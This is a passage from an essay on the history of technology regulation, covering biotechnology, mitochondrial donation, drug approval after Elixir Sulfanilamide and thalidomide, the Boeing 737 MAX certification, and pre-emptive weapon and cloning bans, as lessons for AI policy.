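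In 1986 the White House issued a Coordinated Framework that divided oversight of biotechnology among existing agencies. The FDA would handle foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture plants and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides and some other microbes. That year, after federal review, a company planted engineered tobacco in Wisconsin. In April 1987, with EPA permits, researchers sprayed frost-preventing bacteria on strawberries and potatoes in California, the first authorised outdoor release of engineered bacteria. The EPA had already fined the company behind the strawberry trial for injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission.

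The first engineered whole food was Calgene's slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato, which went on sale in 1994. A 1992 FDA policy had made consultation voluntary for most engineered crops, and Calgene asked for a review of the tomato. The FDA had to approve only one part of it, a protein from a marker gene that Calgene had used to identify the altered plants, as a food additive. The tomato is still usually described as the first engineered whole food that the FDA approved.

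Engineered organisms are a strong counterexample to the claim that regulation comes only after serious harm. The Guidelines came 23 years before Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial that used an engineered virus. A possible earlier case is a 1989 outbreak of illness, 13 years after the Guidelines, linked to a food supplement, tryptophan, that a Japanese firm made with engineered bacteria. The firm had also reduced its filtering, and investigators never established whether the engineering was to blame.

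The claim about first use is also wrong for the United States, though the evidence against it is weaker there because the 1976 ban on release did not bind private companies. The claim is more accurate for China, where farmers were growing engineered tobacco commercially in about 1992, before the first national safety rules for genetic engineering were issued in 1993.

In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott quote an Intel executive who told Congress that the deployment of genetically modified organisms "outpaced attention to" their health and environmental implications. That is a poor description of the official rules, but it is a reasonable complaint about how well they worked. Marchant and colleagues give the example of StarLink maize, which ended up in human food even though regulators had approved it only for animals.

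### Gene editing under older laws

The European Union regulates genetic modification itself as well as the products made with it. A 1990 directive required consent before anyone released or sold a genetically modified organism, and later laws added separate authorisation for food. Authorities assess applications case by case. The United States assigns each product to an agency according to its intended use. Charo notes that the European approach is easier for the public to understand, while the American one draws on experienced regulators but leaves a patchwork of laws that may have gaps.

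Marchant and colleagues think the European approach is irrational. Breeders can make a crop tolerate weedkiller by genetic engineering, or by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations until a suitable plant appears. Europe heavily regulates only the engineered crop, although random mutation may cause many unknown changes. The comparison shows that the method is a poor guide to a crop's risk, but engineered crops might still need review. A regulator could examine any crop with a new trait, however breeders made it.

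The difference became important after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. Asquer and Krachkovskaya, in *Uncertainty, institutions and regulatory responses to emerging technologies*, argue that a new technique rarely arrives in a legal void, because existing institutions provide a default response. For CRISPR, the American and European defaults led to opposite results. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture decided that a mushroom edited to resist browning did not need its permission, because its rules covered organisms that might be plant pests and the mushroom contained no DNA from one. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants were genetically modified organisms, so they needed full authorisation under a 2001 directive.

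Both laws were older than CRISPR and fitted it poorly, which is consistent with the claim about content. The European Commission proposed a revision in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on one in December 2025. Plants whose edits could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the rules once an authority had verified that they qualified. Other edited plants would still need authorisation. The plan gives authorities and companies two years to prepare after the law enters into force, so the older rules still applied in late 2026.

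### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. They have their own small set of genes, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can damage the brain, heart and muscles, and some affected children die young. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA, which contains almost all their genes, into an egg or embryo from a donor with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, although the donor contributes only about 0.1 per cent. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

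Parliament did not regulate in vitro fertilisation (IVF) until 1990, twelve years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required clinics to hold licences from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and did not allow licences for altering the genes of an embryo's cells. In 2008 Parliament tightened the law by forbidding clinics to place in a woman any embryo whose nuclear or mitochondrial DNA had been altered, but it let ministers make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, subject to a vote in both Houses.

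The exception was in the statute before the treatment was ready. A team at Newcastle University showed in 2010 that the method could work in human embryos, and the HFEA then ran a public consultation and commissioned several scientific reviews. Supporters pointed to families who had lost several children. Opponents objected to changes that future generations would inherit and doubted that animal and laboratory studies had shown the treatment to be safe. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords followed by 280 to 48.

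Under the regulations, a clinic needs a specific licence to offer the treatment, and the HFEA must also approve each patient after considering her risk of having a child with serious mitochondrial disease. Charo observes in Issues in Science and Technology that British rules on embryos cover the treatment itself, where it may be used and who may use it. The HFEA asked for more evidence before it accepted any applications, licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017 and approved the first patients soon afterwards.

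In 2023 the HFEA confirmed the first births, of fewer than five children. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that it had treated 22 women. Eight had become pregnant, of whom seven had given birth to eight children and one was still pregnant. All eight children were healthy at birth, and the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent, below the level that usually causes disease. The children are too few and too young for the team to rule out rare or delayed effects, so it is still monitoring their development.

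The British case refutes the claims about first use and first harm. The ban was in force when the treatment became feasible and remained until Parliament replaced it with a licensing requirement. The case also weakens the claim that the content of law always becomes outdated. In 2008, legislators foresaw a particular treatment and gave themselves a way to allow it without passing another Act. The process still took time, and some families may have missed their chance of a healthy child while they waited. The world's first birth from the method came in 2016 in Mexico, where British law did not apply.

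The United States had no such bar. From 1997, a clinic in New Jersey treated infertility by injecting a little material from donors' eggs, including mitochondria, into patients' eggs. About 30 children had been born worldwide from similar procedures by 2001, when the FDA told American clinics that they needed its permission.

### Whether these technologies were special

Critics can accept all these dates and still argue that the circumstances were unusual. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich reports that a common objection to nuclear comparisons in debates about AI is that governments held most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, while industry leads AI development. The equivalent objection for genetic engineering is that the inventors themselves asked for the rules.

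State ownership of reactor fuel helped the AEC. The government lent the fuel to companies, so an unlicensed reactor would have had nothing to run on. Companies were also in no hurry to build reactors, because nuclear electricity cost more than electricity from coal. Participants at a 1957 business symposium saw little prospect of quick profits for a decade. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress helped to insure it against accidents, which Congress did that year. Only six sizeable power reactors had started up by 1962, according to Walker and Wellock. It is much easier for law to stay ahead of an industry that grows so slowly.

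Congress created reactor licences in 1954 because it was about to let private companies into the industry, not because the government owned the technology. Britain's government also owned its nuclear technology, but it opened the Calder Hall power station in 1956 without a licensing law. Parliament passed its first reactor licensing Act in 1959, two years after a fire in a military reactor on the neighbouring Windscale site spread radioactive material across the countryside, and the Act exempted the government's own Atomic Energy Authority. Similarly, the American Army reactor that killed three people in 1961 belonged to the government and needed no licence.

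The objection about scientists is stronger for 1974 to 1976. Berg and his colleagues understood the experiments better than any official did, and researchers were more willing to follow rules their peers had helped write. Yet many of the same scientists lobbied against binding legislation in 1977. They also had little to do with the stricter review of outdoor trials, which came about because campaigners sued over a trial the NIH had approved.

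Neither objection applies to mitochondrial donation. The British government did not own the technique, which a well-equipped fertility clinic could carry out, and the scientists who developed it wanted Parliament to lift a restriction. Britain could act early because it already had a statute and a regulator for IVF. Clinics also needed a licence from that regulator for their ordinary IVF work, and a clinic that offered mitochondrial donation without permission would have risked losing it.

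## Approval required after disasters: medicines and aircraft

Americans took medicines and flew in aeroplanes for years before either needed federal approval, and some died as a result. Once introduced, the first rules applied to every new drug and aircraft before it went into use.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Before 1938, selling a poisonous medicine was legal in most of the United States. A 1906 law let officials act against adulterated or mislabelled drugs but did not require anyone to test medicines. The main exception was vaccines and antitoxins, whose makers needed a federal licence under a 1902 law passed after contaminated batches killed children in St Louis and Camden.

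*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how this law failed in 1937. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that cured streptococcal infections, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a sweet but poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. The medicine caused kidney failure and killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. A few animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic.

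The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and they recovered all but six of the 240 gallons. An "elixir" was by definition a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the FDA could seize it for having a false label. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stalled in Congress for five years. According to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the public outcry led Congress to rework the bill's drug provisions and pass it.

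Under the resulting *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), a company could not sell a new drug across state lines until its application took effect. The application had to include the company's safety tests and the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Officials could refuse it if the tests were inadequate or if there was too little information to tell whether the drug was safe, so the company bore the burden of proof.

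However, the application took effect on the sixtieth day unless officials objected or postponed the date, and they could postpone it only until 180 days after filing. Congress had therefore chosen in 1938 to favour the company if officials did not act in time. Whenever lawmakers require approval, including in recent AI bills, they must choose what happens if the authority misses its deadline.

The Act also exempted most drugs already on sale, and it allowed companies to give unapproved drugs to qualified experts for testing. The FDA historian John Swann says in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* that the law did not explain in any detail how to oversee that testing.

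### Thalidomide

Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960, when it had about a dozen medical officers, some of them part-time. A month later she received an application from the American firm Richardson-Merrell to sell thalidomide, a German sedative already popular in Europe. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors gave her the application because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

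The 60-day limit worried the reviewers. On the fifty-ninth day after an application arrived, they were reminded to write to the company if they had any concerns, because otherwise the drug could go on sale. Kelsey understood that someone had once forgotten to write. A letter calling the application incomplete stopped the 60-day count until the company supplied more evidence. This happened several times with thalidomide, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

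Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found problems. The chemist, who read German, noticed mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals might survive large doses only because little of it entered their blood. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were testimonials rather than scientific studies.

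In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked long-term use of thalidomide to painful nerve damage. Merrell had not told her about this side effect. She thought a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus, so she asked for evidence that it was safe throughout pregnancy. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and offered to add a warning to the label instead of doing another study.

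In November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of reports of birth defects. Merrell withdrew its FDA application the following March. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that the drug harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs.

Kelsey had not predicted these deformities. She objected that Merrell had not shown the drug to be safe, which was enough to block it under the 1938 Act. But the outcome depended heavily on her persistence, because under the Act an overworked reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing.

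The Act also failed to stop some American patients from receiving thalidomide. Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, and told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects related to the drug in the United States, though some of the mothers had got it abroad.

### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for more than two years, at first because of its prices. Few members of Congress were interested in his proposals until newspapers reported Kelsey's part in the thalidomide story in July 1962. Congress passed the Drug Amendments of 1962 that October.

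Under the amendments, a company could no longer sell a new drug simply because the FDA had not objected in time. It had to wait for approval, even if the agency missed its new deadline of 180 days. The company also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Economists have argued ever since about whether this requirement kept useful drugs from patients.

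Requiring proof of efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The new rules on trials were more relevant, because they let the FDA demand animal tests before researchers tested a drug on people, and required researchers to keep records and, with some exceptions, get patients' consent.

Congress extended the efficacy requirement to drugs that had entered the market since 1938. The Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes how government contractors reviewed these drugs during the 1960s. Many older drugs remained exempt. Decades later, the FDA estimated that several hundred unapproved ingredients were still on the market.

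### How the FDA approves a drug today

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. At this stage, the company can still proceed if the agency does not object.

In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III trials can involve several thousand patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Carpenter notes that the regulator sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though not in the same detail. The company therefore has less opportunity to hide a bad trial than if it reported only at the end.

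The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. Kelsey remembered that the thalidomide application filled four volumes the size of telephone directories, while later ones filled 150 or more. The FDA takes 60 days to check whether an application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug could greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The agency accepts these targets in return for fees from the industry.

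Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000. A drug that kills one in 5,000 users could easily pass such a trial and then kill about 200 of its first million users.

After a drug is approved, companies must report adverse events, and the FDA can require further trials, order new warnings or withdraw the drug. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a long trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

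### Certifying aircraft

Aircraft licensing in the United States was a response to many crashes rather than a single one. Connecticut passed a law on flying in 1911, and other states followed, but the federal government left civil aviation largely unregulated for more than twenty years after the Wright brothers' first flight. After the First World War, pilots bought surplus military aeroplanes and sold rides at fairs, and many of them crashed. Manufacturers and early airlines asked for federal rules because fear of flying was hurting their business.

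In 1925, soon after a Navy airship broke up in a storm, killing 14 people, President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation. The next year Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which gave the Department of Commerce power to license pilots and judge whether aircraft were fit to fly. In March 1927 the department issued its first type certificate, or design approval, for the Buhl Airster, a small biplane.

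The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now certifies aircraft. It first agrees with the manufacturer which safety rules apply to a design, adds special conditions for unusual features, and settles how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each requirement. Engineers then analyze the design and test it on the ground and in flight before the FAA issues a type certificate for it. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA examines its factory and quality controls. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

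*Certified Safe* bases its proposed AI licence mainly on type certification, and points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Flying is still very safe, but this is due to pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation as well as certification.

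A manufacturer that changes an approved design can ask for an amended type certificate. It must usually bring the altered parts up to current standards, but the FAA makes exceptions, for example where that would be impractical. Amendments let manufacturers avoid repeating tests on parts that haven't changed, and also give them a reason to keep modifying an old aircraft instead of designing a new one.

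### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. Boeing designed the 737 MAX, its twelfth derivative, to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines tended to raise its nose in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s so that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

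Boeing's own employees did much of the review. In *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), Elias explains that Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 who did this work at Boeing. By November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the MAX met its requirements. Delegation lets the agency use engineers who know the aircraft well, but those engineers depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

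The original version of MCAS operated only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, made it about four times as powerful and let it act on a reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The officials who set pilot training also did not know how powerful MCAS had become when they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

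Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS malfunction in about four seconds. Its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, but Boeing did not tell the FAA because the rules did not require it to. Preliminary findings from a House investigation, quoted by Good Morning America, accused Boeing of playing down the fact that MCAS was a new system to avoid closer scrutiny.

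The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, describes the crashes that followed in detail. In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain reported some warnings after landing but did not mention this solution.

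The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing another 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

Investigators also faulted maintenance and the crews' actions. Lion Air's mechanic, for example, supplied photographs of a different aircraft as evidence of the sensor repair. But sensors fail and crews make mistakes, so a proper review should have rejected a design that let one bad sensor repeatedly push an airliner towards the ground.

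The FAA had a chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had already told airlines how pilots should respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March and other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and did not allow it to return until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

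Delegation is only part of the explanation. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

### The 2020 reform and its results

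In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the employees who act on its behalf and check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on important new features.

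Some evidence suggests that review has become stricter. By the end of 2025, the FAA had still not certified two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which Boeing had planned to have certified years earlier. But Congress loosened one requirement of the 2020 Act, that any airliner certified after December 2022 have a modern crew-alerting system. It lifted that deadline for the two MAX models in return for other safety improvements.

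Problems have continued in production and maintenance. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA limited Boeing's production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In 2019 the FAA had also taken back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, but it returned part of that job in September 2025.

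Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 MAX Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) describes a government audit of how the FAA handled another fault. A safety device in the MAX's engines can release oil into the air supply after a bird strike and fill the cockpit with smoke. The auditors found that the FAA had largely followed its own policies but had not fully resolved several of the accident investigators' concerns. Another audit, reported by Yamat (2026), found that the FAA had too few staff to oversee maintenance at United Airlines properly. Neither audit directly tests the new certification rules, and the FAA's handling of the next airliner with an unfamiliar control system will be a better test of them.

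### Late for the first products, early for later ones

The table gives the four dates for each technology as a whole and for one later product.

| | Medicines in general | Thalidomide | Aeroplanes in general | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Ancient times | 1954, first synthesis | 1903, the Wright brothers' flight | 2016, first flight |
| Law (US) | 1938, for most new drugs | 1938 | 1926, the first federal law | 1926 |
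| First use | Ancient times | 1957 in Germany; never on sale in the US | 1909, the US Army's first aeroplane | 2017 |
| First recognised harm | Long before 1937 | By 1960, nerve damage; 1961, birth defects | 1908, a passenger's death in an Army trial | 2018 |

The history of medicines and aeroplanes as a whole supports the claim that regulation trails technology, but thalidomide and the MAX are exceptions, because the law already required approval when they were developed. There was also commercial demand to sell thalidomide, which Merrell hoped to have in shops by Christmas 1960.

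A believer in the pacing problem could reply that every improvement to the rules also followed a disaster. Congress stopped treating the regulator's silence as approval after thalidomide, and it required manufacturers to disclose more after 346 people had died. This is a fair criticism of Congress, but slow understanding was only part of the cause. In both 1937 and 1962, reformers had already drafted bills but lacked the votes to pass them. The disasters persuaded enough legislators to vote for the bills, although the Elixir deaths also led to a better bill.

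The Boeing 737 MAX was a different kind of failure. The law requiring approval was in force long before the aircraft existed, and it gave the FAA the power to refuse approval. But Boeing withheld information that FAA reviewers needed, and the FAA relied too much on Boeing to judge its own work. Regulators can still approve an unsafe product even when the approval rule is in place early.

### When the first disaster may be too large

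*Certified Safe* compares AI today with the period just before the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster. Developers decide for themselves how much to test, and stronger rules already have political support. If the comparison holds, an AI disaster would prompt Congress to act, and later models would be safer.

Waiting for a disaster would be a terrible way to get a law, and it would work only if the first disaster was small enough to recover from. The American Medical Association heard about the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths on 11 October 1937 and soon found the poison. The supply was 240 gallons, and inspectors could retrieve the bottles. Regulators could ground every Boeing 737 MAX within days. A dangerous model with open weights would be much harder to withdraw, and if someone used a model to make a contagious pathogen, the harm could spread far beyond the model's users.

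Carpenter warns of the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that nothing can be much worse than the worst event so far. He suggests that imagining possible disasters may matter at least as much as estimating their probability. This is a reason not to wait for proof from experience, but imagined disasters can also lead to unnecessary or badly aimed rules.

In the 1938 Act, Congress required companies to show that any new drug was safe, rather than only banning diethylene glycol. Kelsey later used that requirement against a completely different danger. This suggests that lawmakers can write a useful rule without knowing what the next disaster will be, but the same approach would be harder to apply to AI. As Carpenter points out, drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them. If nobody has a good test for a model's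 worst risks, an official who demands proof of safety may have to refuse every model or accept weak evidence.

Legislators could also learn from smaller accidents and from disasters abroad. Thalidomide did most of its damage in other countries, yet it changed American law. But a warning helps only if people act on it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew the cause and had an estimate of the danger, and still left the MAX in service.

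## Uses banned before they were deployed

A pre-emptive ban prohibits a use of a technology outright before anyone has put it into practice. It usually covers one use and leaves the others legal, as the European Union's bans on certain AI practices do. Lawmakers who pass one accept the risk that someone will later have a good reason for the use. Governments have tried such bans on weapons, human cloning and supersonic passenger flights.

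### Blinding laser weapons

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Lasers can also blind people, because the eye's lens focuses the beam on the retina, where it burns the tissue. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject again at a Red Cross conference in 1986. A few states interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction, as Doswald-Beck recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996).

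Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. The ICRC took up the campaign and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. They studied how the weapons worked, what sudden blindness does to people and whether existing law banned such weapons. They disagreed about existing law, but most wanted a new treaty. Sceptical governments replied that it was better to be blinded than killed. That would be a good argument if lasers replaced bullets, but soldiers might well have used both.

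The campaign got its chance in 1995, when governments met in Vienna to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. They had called the conference to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to get lasers onto the agenda.

By then the weapons were close to sale. That spring the Chinese arms company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that was designed to disable enemy sights but could also blind people up to a kilometre away. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch (1995) described ten American laser weapon programmes and argued that all ten weapons could blind people.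 The US had sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War, though Human Rights Watch found that troops had not used them. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign because officials could no longer treat the problem as distant.

At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers. Members of Congress pressed the government to change its position, and 51 of them signed a letter in July. On 31 August the government approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser, Human Rights Watch reported. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and endorsed the negotiations. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October, after spending $23 million on it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun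 That Blinds Ruled Out*. On 13 October the conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons.

The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ICRC had proposed a broader ban on blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Many governments wanted to protect lasers used for range-finding and targeting, and Britain and France worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could be accused of doing it deliberately.

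The final text therefore exempts incidental blinding. It also exempts lasers aimed at optical equipment, which leaves a soldier looking through binoculars with little protection. An early draft included a possible ban on production, but the final version allows states to develop, make and store the weapons.

Dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight, are also legal. Human Rights Watch warned in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that soldiers could easily use them to blind people on purpose. Soldiers and police now use dazzlers, for example, to warn people approaching checkpoints. Laser Focus World's *Laser dazzlers are deployed* puts their power at about 200 milliwatts, a limit meant to reduce the risk of permanent damage.

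The protocol came into force in July 1998 and had 110 parties by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Since 1998 there has been no confirmed case of an army using a laser built to blind. But the protocol has no inspectors, so a state could keep such weapons secretly. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese forces in Djibouti of shining military-grade lasers at its aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen, which China denied.

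The ban on blinding laser weapons may have come after the first victim. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports the ICRC's view that one of the first victims was an American soldier in the Gulf War, who lost his sight when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The flash may have come from an ordinary range-finder, which the protocol allows.

### Explosive bullets and bombs from balloons

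When the protocol came into force, the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed on the battlefield. *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reproduces the statement. The 1868 ban covered explosive bullets. The Russian army had developed one in 1863 to blow up ammunition wagons, and by 1867 it had a version that also burst on contact with soft surfaces, including human bodies. Russia offered to give up the bullets if other countries did the same. In the St Petersburg Declaration, 19 states agreed not to fire explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams at one another.

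The ICRC's description slightly overstates how early the ban came. Union troops had already fired some explosive bullets in the American Civil War, though the bullets were not yet in widespread use. The ban also applied only to wars between the signatories. Britain had insisted on this limit, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonial wars. In the First World War, airmen fired explosive bullets at airships. Governments came to accept that use, but the ban on shooting people with them has largely lasted.

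At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. Delegates objected that balloons were too inaccurate, and they set a time limit because they expected steerable airships to aim better. The states gave up little by agreeing, since Austria's attempt to bomb Venice from unmanned balloons in 1849 had hardly any effect.

By the next conference, in 1907, both airships and aeroplanes had flown. France, Germany and Italy were making progress in aviation and opposed a renewal. Britain had refused to ratify the original ban but now wanted to extend it, because aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. Too few of the major powers ratified the renewal for it to have much effect. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

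A 2025 article in *International Affairs* compares these two bans with the one on lasers, and finds surprisingly few other attempts to regulate a weapon in advance. Campaigners usually rely on public outrage, but an unused weapon has no victims, so governments that want it can dismiss the danger as hypothetical. Campaigners can address this by linking the new weapon to one people already hate. The ICRC did this in 1994 by putting a picture of soldiers blinded by poison gas on the cover of a brochure about lasers.

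The article argues that advance bans are most likely to succeed when states expect a weapon to do great moral harm and bring little military benefit. Governments saw limited use for blinding lasers, whereas by 1907 several thought bombing might decide wars. But states sometimes support banning a useful weapon too. In 1899 other European powers were keen to prohibit expanding "dum-dum" bullets, partly because they thought the ban would mainly hurt Britain. Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

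The article also defends bans that fail, because later lawmakers can build on them. In 1907 states extended an existing rule against attacking undefended towns to cover bombardment "by whatever means", including from the air. But they did not agree on a full set of rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, after bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. The 1899 ban failed to stop the use it was meant to stop. Its later influence is worth recording, but almost any ban would count as a success by that standard.

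The delegates who adopted the laser protocol at the Vienna conference had come to negotiate stricter rules on landmines but could not finish them, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. Mines were causing far more suffering, but many armies already relied on them, while no army relied on blinding lasers.

### Human reproductive cloning

Reproductive cloning would produce a child with almost the same genes as an existing person. Scientists would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from that person's body and place the resulting embryo in a womb. Scottish researchers did this with sheep, and Dolly was born in July 1996.

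The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, responded in January 1998 with a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It took effect in 2001 and binds only the states that have ratified it, which do not include Britain or Germany. Germany had already made cloning a crime in 1991.

Britain's ban on human cloning failed to cover a new technique. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibited replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but Dolly's creators had used an unfertilised egg. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that embryos made in this way fell outside the Act. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 19 days later, making it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Parliament could close the gap quickly because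 hardly anyone wanted to defend cloning babies. In 2008 it replaced the 2001 Act with general rules on which embryos clinics may implant.

At the United Nations, almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and France and Germany proposed a treaty against it in 2001. The United States and others wanted the treaty to also prohibit cloning embryos for research, which Britain allowed. In 2005 the General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty. The declaration opposed all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity.

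The US Congress split over the same issue. The House passed bills to ban all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, so no federal law bans reproductive cloning. Some states do ban it, and the FDA says anyone who wants to try it needs the agency's permission.

No one has verified the birth of a cloned child. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced such a birth in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

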